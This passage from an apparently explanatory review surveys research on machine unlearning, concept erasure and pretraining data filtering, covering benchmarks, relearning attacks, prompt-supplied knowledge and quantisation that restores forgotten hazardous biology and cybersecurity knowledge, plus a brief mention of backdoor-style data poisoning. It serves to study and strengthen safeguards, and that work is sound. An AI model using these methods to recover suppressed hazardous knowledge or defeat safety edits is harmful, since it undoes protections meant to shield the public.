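The same experiments also showed severe under-inclusion. After the team erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars, still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. Erasing "bird" left "red bird" intact. Erased styles can return in the same way, as they did after concept ablation. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a model that had lost "Van Gogh style" through another method produced it again for "A painting of starry night". These edits seem to have acted largely on the erased word rather than on everything people take it to include.

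Erasure sometimes moved a property to the wrong object. When Saha and colleagues erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, they got a wooden bird. Across such prompts, CLIP detected the erased object's attribute on the other object in 52% to 61% of pictures, up from 35%. Erasing a concept's variants one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once. However, this requires listing the variants first, and "couch" alone had 63.

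Other ways of specifying the target can also affect neighbouring concepts. Reference pictures can cover more of a concept than its name does, but *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that they may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. Some methods confine the edit to the part of the picture that shows the target. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that choosing where to erase does not determine which meanings to preserve, so the edit can still weaken closely related categories.

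### What language models lose

In language models, too, the damage spreads beyond the target. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately and tested the resulting models on all ten areas using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 raised perplexity to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same area and 2.4 times on the other areas. In a multiple-choice quiz, the model lost 9.3 points on the forgotten passages and 2.9 on distant subjects. NPO did far less damage, but it also changed the model much less on the forget set.

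Some of this damage is predictable. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to estimate, before any unlearning, how much unlearning one set of passages would affect another. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best statistical model explained 82% of the variation when tested on each subject area in turn after training on the others, and 71% on a separate final area. The most useful predictors were relationships between the two sets, such as how close they were in meaning. A developer could use such a forecast to compare the likely damage from several boundaries, but would still have to decide how much damage is acceptable.

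*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether marking the boundary in the training data reduces the damage. One of its four targets was the Challenger disaster of 1986, split into 25 facts, such as how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart. The model had to forget each fact however a user asked for it, but keep what it had learned about the shuttle's earlier flights, the Columbia disaster and Challenger Deep, the deepest point in the ocean. It also had to keep answering unrelated questions of the same form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

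The first experiments tested six methods on Llama 3.2 with an older dataset that didn't mark these distinctions. Before unlearning, the model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle itself. Afterwards, it answered no more than 16% with any method. Five of the six unlearned models couldn't say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". Despite this damage, a user could still recover 96% of the disaster facts after NPO, each with at least one phrasing.

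With gradient ascent plus a retain term, using data with labelled neighbours cut the share of recoverable facts from 16% to 4%. It also raised the score on knowledge the model should keep from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%. JensUn++, the team's own method, removed all 25 facts and scored 50.5% on that knowledge. RMU, which redirects a model's internal activations, still left every fact recoverable.

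These are the best results from the people developing these methods, and they show that an algorithm can follow a fairly fine boundary once someone has drawn it. But Peleg and colleagues had to decide that the shuttle's first flight was not part of the disaster. They say the retain set "defines the effective forget set", which is close to the critics' argument. A single event on a known date is also much easier to mark off than a branch of chemistry.

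### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Dual-use knowledge is even harder because the same facts serve harmful and harmless purposes. Kale and Harris (2026) argue in *ConceptGuard* that unlearning should remove the harmful uses of a concept and keep the harmless ones. Their benchmark, from August 2026, contains 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103). The harmful half of each pair is an unsafe answer that GPT-3.5 wrote for a public dataset. GPT-5 identified the concept behind that answer and wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept, in a similar form.

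Kale and Harris trained models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful one. A separate model scored the harmfulness of answers to harmful questions and the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones, each from 0 to 1. Contextual separation is helpfulness minus harmfulness. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model to give unwanted tokens lower probabilities.

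| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Both, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The last row applies the retraining standard to this extra stage of training, and RMU reached only half the separation of that standard. Gradient ascent made the model safe mainly by making it unhelpful. Every unlearning method did worse than ordinary alignment training, which teaches the model to refuse the harmful prompts. The comparison somewhat favours refusal training because the test questions closely resembled the training prompts. It also doesn't show whether any harmful knowledge was removed from the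 weights.

RMU did better on larger models, with separation rising from 0.26 to 0.53 as the Qwen 2.5 models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, though Kale and Harris didn't train a harmless-only model at the largest size for comparison. Results for individual concepts didn't carry over between models. "Automation" was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. The pairs may make the task too easy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, so a model could partly tell the halves apart by style. But Kale and Harris didn't tune the methods' settings, and careful tuning might narrow the gap.

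Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, published in October, uses the harmless halves of these pairs as a constraint on how the weights may change. The method runs harmless questions through the model and records the activations entering a layer. It then finds the directions that account for 95% of their squared length and places them, as perpendicular unit vectors, in the columns of a matrix V. If ΔW is the change that unlearning would make to the layer's weights W, the method applies

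W_new = W + ΔW (I − V Vᵀ)

An activation that lies entirely within the protected directions has the form h = V a, for some list of numbers a. Since VᵀV = I, the bracket turns V a into V a − V a = 0. So W_new h = W h, and the layer's output for that activation stays the same whatever ΔW is. In the layers Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which left the rest available for the edit. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 5% of the squared length, or harmless questions unlike those in the sample.

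The main version computes the weight change ΔW by gradient ascent on hazardous computer-security texts. On Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with hazardous requests in 519 held-out pairs fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still complied with every harmless request. On these results alone, the method appears to separate hazardous requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

But the original model had also complied with every harmless request, and so did a control version that Ronchetti trained without the projection. The test therefore doesn't show that the projection protected anything. It also measured only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was right. The control resisted hazardous requests better than the projected version when one or more harmless examples came first. Over all the prompting tests, it complied 1.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the projected version.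 Ronchetti suggests that the control's handling of the harmless examples was damaged, but the compliance test had detected no such damage.

The method removed little of the hazardous knowledge. Qwen's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, and Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers models towards refusing. SmolLM3 almost never refused before or after unlearning. Granite-4.2's score on hazardous knowledge fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its general knowledge score on MMLU also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. This is over-inclusion again, and it extends beyond the neighbouring topics the method was supposed to protect.

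Even a method that passed all these tests would have learned a boundary between harmful and harmless that somebody chose. Kale and Harris told GPT-5 to leave out concepts for which just seeking information might be harmful, so their pairs don't cover explicit bioterrorism, where the choice of boundary matters most. Their harmful and harmless questions also differ in wording, which the model can learn to use to tell them apart. But a fraudster and a bank's security trainer can ask in the same words how phishing emails win people's trust, and the model has to give them the same answer.

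## Is it enough to leave a concept out of the training data?

If a model can't tell a fraudster from a security trainer, its developer may prefer that it never learn the subject. The simplest method is data filtering, or leaving unwanted material out of the training data. The resulting model meets the retraining standard by definition, but it may still have learned the concept. Researchers have tested this possibility with both pictures and text.

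### Mickey Mouse in the holiday photographs

CommonCanvas is a family of image generators trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. The pictures lacked suitable captions, so the team had another AI model write them. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the collection held about 70 million images, less than 3% of the size of LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Even so, people rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2.

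The training collection contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, yet the model drew a recognisable Mickey when Cooper, Bogen and colleagues prompted it with "Mickey Mouse". It could do this because the collection included people's own photographs, such as snapshots from Disney World. A visitor who photographs a costumed Mickey can license the photograph, but not Disney's character in it.

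Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, also got a CommonCanvas model to generate SpongeBob SquarePants. They describe him as absent from the training data, but they infer this from the licences, and Mickey's case shows that a licensed collection can still contain a character. They conclude that a retrained model is an unreliable standard for unlearning. They argue that developers should instead certify outputs, for example by showing that a model produces infringing content at most 5% of the time. They concede that such a guarantee can fail when users deliberately probe for the forgotten material.

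CommonCanvas sorted pictures by licence, not by what they showed. A filter that recognised Mickey in the snapshots might have worked better, so the example shows only that this forget set was too narrow. But there are reasons to doubt that a more thorough filter would be enough.

### What a model can work out from the rest

A model combines what it learned from different examples, so it can partly reconstruct something that none of them contained. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured this by taking two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and training small language models with certain topics left out. A model trained without the stories on "A Deadline or Time Limit" still predicted their text as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because most of what happens in a story about a deadline also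 happens in other stories.

The same thing happens with pictures. Alkhatib and colleagues retrained an image classifier without a set of photographs, and its accuracy on them fell from 84% to 33%. They also had the original and retrained models each give a shortlist of plausible labels, long enough to include the right one about 95% of the time on ordinary images. For the omitted photographs, the retrained model's shortlists included the right label almost as often as the original's.

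A model can also learn a concept from small scraps that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French although OpenAI had trained it on English documents, some of which contained short French phrases.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Users can also supply what the training data lacked. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this "ununlearning" with a toy example. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly. The model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it. If M is the original model, M′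 the unlearned one, q a question about the removed subject and p the user's explanation, then

M′(p + q) ≈ M(q)

In the more serious version, a developer could delete every text that uses the word "bomb", and a user could then describe a substance with the properties of an explosive under another name. A model with enough chemistry knowledge and reasoning ability might work out a recipe. Better unlearning would not help, because even a model that never saw the deleted texts might do this. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, which is a form of suppression.

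The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and the strength of that argument depends on how much the user has to supply. A user who pastes in a complete recipe gains little from the model, because they could have read the recipe themselves, but one who supplies only a definition and gets back the steps that follow from it gains much more.

### Deep Ignorance

The best-known evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers wanted an open-weight language model that knew little about hazardous biology and would be hard to teach about it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used a higher share of instructional and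 specialised material.

The filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from the 24,453 biology papers in the forget set that accompanies WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. This cleared almost 92% of the documents.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those that it scored as hazardous.

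The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that matched the list, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the final-phase data. Another version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP's biology questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder test, in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this test, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

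They then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them further on the WMDP papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, as RMU does. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models none of the missing material.

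This resistance has limits. The team's attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, because a collection like WMDP's is expensive to build. The test also favored the filter, because the filter's list of terms came from the collection of papers that accompanies the benchmark, and a developer worried about an uncatalogued danger would have no such list.

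Filtering did not stop models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the abstract in the prompt.

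### Smaller effects and larger models

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, with a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every training document with a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content, dropped those above a threshold, and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

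The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so this is weak evidence either way. Chen and colleagues left open whether further training or prompting would bring the knowledge back. Their most useful finding may be that adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on real training data made the resulting model slightly better at the weapons questions, even though Sonnet was their best classifier on AI-written test documents. A filter that looks accurate in tests may therefore perform differently on real training data.

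Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, since an otherwise harmless document can contain a hazardous sentence. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The strongest version replaced each medical token with a placeholder. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering was much less effective, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both methods had a stronger effect on larger models. On questions from two medical examinations, the filtered models scored around chance, while their knowledge of biology fell slightly and their other knowledge hardly at all.

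Relearning was also slower after filtering than after unlearning, but the difference depended on the kind of filter. At the largest model size, recovering medical ability took 13 times as much training text after token replacement as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although it compared filtering with different safeguards and used different tests.

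Rathi and Radford found that token replacement made models better at refusing dangerous questions, although ignorance might be expected to make such questions harder to recognise. After some training in refusal, the filtered models declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever declined ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this to a model's ability to easily tell familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones.

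These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. They can't explain the result, partly because developers rarely publish how much data they filtered. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of scale could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed. When they added random errors to their own labels, the filter became much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold compensates for some errors but also removes more harmless text.

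### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Some researchers have tried to make training tolerate those errors. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and later delete it. To confine biology to that part, they treat the training texts in three ways:

- Texts labelled as biology change only the reserved weights.
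- Some texts labelled as other subjects pass through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other texts, including any biology that the labels missed, train the whole model in the ordinary way.

Missed texts do less harm with this method than with filtering. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. After they deleted the reserved weights, the rest of the model had learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or 0.7% as many.

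They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. Relearning it took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps, but it had less knowledge of those neighbouring subjects.

Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module for each subject to every layer, alongside a large core module. The layer's output is

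h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E_i is the i-th module, and m_i is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. One training run replaced the five that filtering would have needed to produce the same five versions.

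With a module turned off, the model performed much like one trained on filtered data. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger models lost more knowledge of the removed subjects. The model also resisted relearning about as well as the one trained on filtered data, but the relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would partly restore the removed knowledge.

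Confining knowledge in this way does not meet the retraining standard. In the 800-million-parameter model, about half of the batches of specialist text also changed the core weights, so that text still has some influence on the remaining model. This may not matter to a safety authority, but someone who objects to the use of their work in training would still have the same complaint.

### Cost, timing and precision

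| | Data filtering | Removable weights | Unlearning after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must choose the target | Before training | Before training | At any time |
| Extra cost | Under 1% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance* | 5–6% more computation in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test | Usually seconds to hours |
| Cost of a new target | A new training run | A new training run | Another edit |
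| Effect of missed examples | The whole model learns from them | The reserved weights absorb most of what they teach | Varies with the method |
| Relearning | Slow | About as slow as after filtering | Usually fast |

Filtering takes little extra work only when a developer is about to train a model anyway, so it suits a hazard known in advance, such as bioweapons, but does little for a studio that complains after the model's release. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

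Filtering can also remove harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. This over-inclusion does less visible damage than a bad edit to a finished model, because the model can often learn the same harmless facts from other documents. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how well filtering can work for dual-use subjects such as computer security.

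### Specialised knowledge and famous characters

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without having learned any particular fact. Other studies support the claim about general tendencies. Models trained on data filtered for toxic content have sometimes been easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data.

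The experiments with text also suggest that leaving out a subject has more effect when it shares little with the rest of the training data. Leaving out medical documents set a model back to about a thirtieth of the training computation, while the model that had seen no deadline stories was still at 65%. The contrast is large, though the numbers are only roughly comparable because the models and measurements differ. Medicine has its own vocabulary and thousands of facts that rarely appear elsewhere. Being specialised is not enough, however, since Casper and colleagues report that filtering produced lasting ignorance of entire scientific fields but not of narrower scientific topics. One possible reason is that a model can reconstruct a narrow topic from the field around it.

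Famous characters have most of the features that make a concept hard to filter out of training data. Pictures of characters such as Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse appear in many places besides official sources, and encyclopaedias retell their stories. A user can also describe such a character in a sentence, and a picture with Mickey's ears, gloves and red shorts may be recognisable even if the rest is wrong. By contrast, one wrong step can make a laboratory protocol useless.

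That explanation fits the evidence, but no experiment described here tests it directly. The successful filters removed knowledge from language models, as measured mostly by exam questions and text prediction. CommonCanvas is an image generator, and nobody searched its training data for Mickey to remove him. A fair comparison would require searching an image collection for one character, deleting every picture found, training a generator on the rest, and then trying to bring the character back with descriptions and a few new pictures.

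## How can anyone tell whether a concept is gone?

If an image generator stops drawing Mickey Mouse on request, whether the concept is gone depends on the test. Researchers use at least four standards, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Four standards

- The output standard: the model no longer produces the concept, whatever the prompt.
- The retraining standard: the model is indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set.
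- The activation standard: the model's internal activations no longer carry the concept.
- The relearning standard: the concept does not return quickly when someone trains the model a little further.

CommonCanvas never trained on Disney's own drawings, so it meets the retraining standard for them, but it fails the output standard because it still generates images of Mickey Mouse.

The output and activation standards can also give different results. Yamashita and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 20 famous people from Llama 3.1, training until the model gave no correct answers about them or reached 200 rounds. They then took the activation for the last token of each name, found the 50 vocabulary tokens it pointed to most strongly, and measured what share came from texts about that person. The share was almost the same as before unlearning. Their own method, which makes a name look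 unfamiliar to the model, lowered the share substantially. But when they stopped training early to protect other knowledge, the model still answered 46.8% of questions about its targets correctly, down from 81.1%.

Activations can also make a concept look gone when the model still retains it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) notes that simple classifiers fail to read the supposedly forgotten answers from the activations of models treated with RMU. Yet users can still get those models to give the answers.

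In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the former bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, so it had kept something that its outputs did not reveal. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean as slowly as the model it had copied.

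This result shows that the retraining standard is ambiguous, because Yoon and colleagues allow a model to be compared with a retrained one on either weights or behaviour. The imitator very nearly passed the comparison of behaviour, but its weights still gave it a head start.

Slow relearning isn't conclusive evidence that the information is gone from the weights, either. Some methods deliberately make a model hard to train further, and Deeb and Roger warn that these methods can distort a test based on relearning speed.

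Even the output standard is hard to check, since testers can try only a sample of prompts. Li and colleagues report that prompts written to defeat an edit can bring back erased concepts in image generators. A model may also infer a forgotten fact from others it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that searches for such chains of reasoning and unlearns enough of the supporting facts to break them all.

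### What the benchmarks measure

Four benchmarks dominate the research on language models. Yoon and colleagues compare what each of them tests:

| Benchmark | What the model must forget | Main measures | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors | Probability of right answers relative to wrong ones | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter novels | Copied wording, factual answers, signs of training on the text | Only for signs of training |
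| RWKU | Famous people | Fill-in-the-blank and other questions, including hostile prompts | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy | No |

TOFU comes closest to the retraining standard. Its statistical test compares the unlearned and retrained models on a "truth ratio", the probability a model gives the correct answer relative to wrong ones. However, Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU's questions without the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting, which makes TOFU a test of outputs.

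MUSE uses both kinds of measure, and they can disagree. The figures below are for the Harry Potter novels and come from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The copying score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real wording, and the two knowledge scores compare its answers with the correct ones. The membership score reflects how well an observer can tell from the model's probabilities that the novels were in its training data. A score of zero means the observer does exactly as well as with the retrained model.

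| Model | Copying | Knowledge of the novels | Membership | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4 | 13.4 | −42.6 | 58.6 |

A model retrained without the Harry Potter novels still scores above zero on tests of copying and question answering, because any two passages of English share some wording and its retain set included fan-written encyclopaedia pages about Harry Potter. Gradient ascent gets perfect scores for forgetting because the model has stopped giving useful answers to anything. Copying less than the retrained model doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded. A model treated with NPO also copies less, but its membership score is closer to the original model's than to zero, so the novels still influence it.

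### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard, and they sort its other uses by aim. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation (making a model unreliable on a subject), and the Harry Potter experiment as knowledge editing. Refusal training and output filters have their own categories. All of these may be useful, but none guarantees a model like one that never trained on the data.

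Their best argument concerns what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a company trains its model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The owner of the solutions demands that the model unlearn them. If the model refuses to answer those problems, it passes an output test, but the company still benefits from the model's improved mathematical ability. The retraining standard requires the model to lose whatever ability it gained from the data, even if the ability is harmless and the company would like to keep it.

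An attacker may poison training data with examples that cause a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Asking the model to repeat those examples would not show whether it still misbehaves. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects.

They therefore ask researchers who claim unlearning to name their comparison model. If full retraining costs too much, this could be the last version saved before the disputed data was added, or a smaller model retrained for the comparison.

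The retraining standard is less attractive to someone whose complaint isn't about training data. A safety authority has little reason to accept a model that can still work out a dangerous answer just because a retrained model gives the same one. If the developer plans to release the weights, the authority should care more about whether the model can relearn the concept. A film studio that objects to pictures of its characters has reason to judge the outputs, as Kwon and colleagues do on the copyright holder's behalf in their benchmark.

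Yoon and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that preventing certain answers is often enough, and that a retrained model may still give the unwanted answer if the information also appears in data it was allowed to use. But they see removing data and preventing answers as separate goals that need separate names. They would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if researchers tied each to a definite guarantee and tested for it.

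Those who would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the material have a good case. In the MUSE results, a copying score of zero is perfect if unlearning means preventing copying, but a mismatch if it means behaving like the retrained model. Reserving the word would not make retraining the right standard for every complaint. It would mainly stop developers from promising that standard and then testing only the outputs.

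### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

If an attacker trains a model on the forgotten facts and the model then outputs them, the training may have recovered old knowledge or taught it again. A relearning test of this kind can't distinguish the two, so Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 experiment to do so.

They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it had dated from 1949 and the training data had said so. If unlearning has fully removed the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In the language of information theory,

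I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They tried to make a model unlearn all five groups, then trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups give no clues to the fifth, any accuracy above chance had to come from information left in the weights.

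They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient ascent with a retain term, to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. For facts from the model's original training, the attack restored accuracy to at least 88% of its level before unlearning with every method. That percentage somewhat overstates the attack's success, because guessing on four-option questions already scores 25%. Even so, the methods had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

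Some results suggest that facts added in a brief extra round of training are harder to recover after unlearning than facts learned during the original training. The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks test models that learned the target material in such an extra round, so they may make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why the knowledge returns so easily. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and found the directions in which these varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and further training mainly changed them back. Using a simplified model of training, they derive the share of a change that an attacker reverses:

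share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If an attacker trains just long enough to reverse 90% of the change along a dominant direction, the same training reverses only about 2% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it on Llama 3.1 with the attack from Deeb and Roger. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. MLP Breaking pushes certain activations away from their original directions, and CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from each training update.

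| Method | General knowledge | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The attack restored about 90% of the lost accuracy after RMU but only 18% after the best combination, which barely reduced general knowledge. Adding MCU to RMU alone did little, and CIR accounts for much of the improvement in the last row. The explanation based on dominant directions is plausible, but MCU is not enough to act on it.

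A low score after this attack suggests that little of the knowledge is left. The model may still be easy to teach, since someone who has the missing material can train the model on it directly. The attack is designed to exclude that case.

### Rounding the weights

Forgotten knowledge can return without any training at all. People who run open-weight models often quantise them, which means rounding the weights to a small set of values so that the model needs less memory. With N bits per weight, a common rule is

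Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 200, rounding to four bits gives steps of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, both values would round to zero and the change would be lost. Rounding to eight bits gives steps of about 1.56, so the two values become about 3.1 and 4.7, and the change remains.

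Researchers keep most changes made by unlearning small to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE's highest learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is a thirtieth of the one Meta used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They predicted that four-bit rounding would undo much of the unlearning.

At full precision, models unlearned with methods that gave some protection to other knowledge kept 21% of what they were supposed to forget. After their weights were rounded to four bits, they kept 83%. For the Harry Potter novels, four-bit rounding raised the copying score of the model treated with NPO and a retain term from 0.4 to 66.0. Eight-bit rounding, which is finer, barely changed the score, as expected.

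This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than most relearning tests provide, because rounding adds no information about the novels. Rounding also left the retrained model's copying score almost unchanged, at 13.6 compared with 14.3. Someone who isn't an attacker could also reverse the unlearning, since rounding is a routine way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware.

Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy that takes larger steps but updates only the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. After rounding, NPO's copying score stayed at zero, but its score for knowledge of the novels was still 24.4, near the retrained model's level. The remedy was also sensitive to its settings. Combined with gradient ascent and a retain term, it wiped out the model's already low score on a general quiz. *KUDA* (2026), which presents a more recent method that works on internal representations,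 reports no evident recovery under low-bit rounding. Rounding therefore seems to undo only some unlearning methods, and developers can test for this with little effort before release.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about image generators. If an edited model no longer draws a dog when prompted for one, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, which they call "destruction-based removal", or the word "dog" may no longer lead it to draw one, which they call "guidance-based avoidance".

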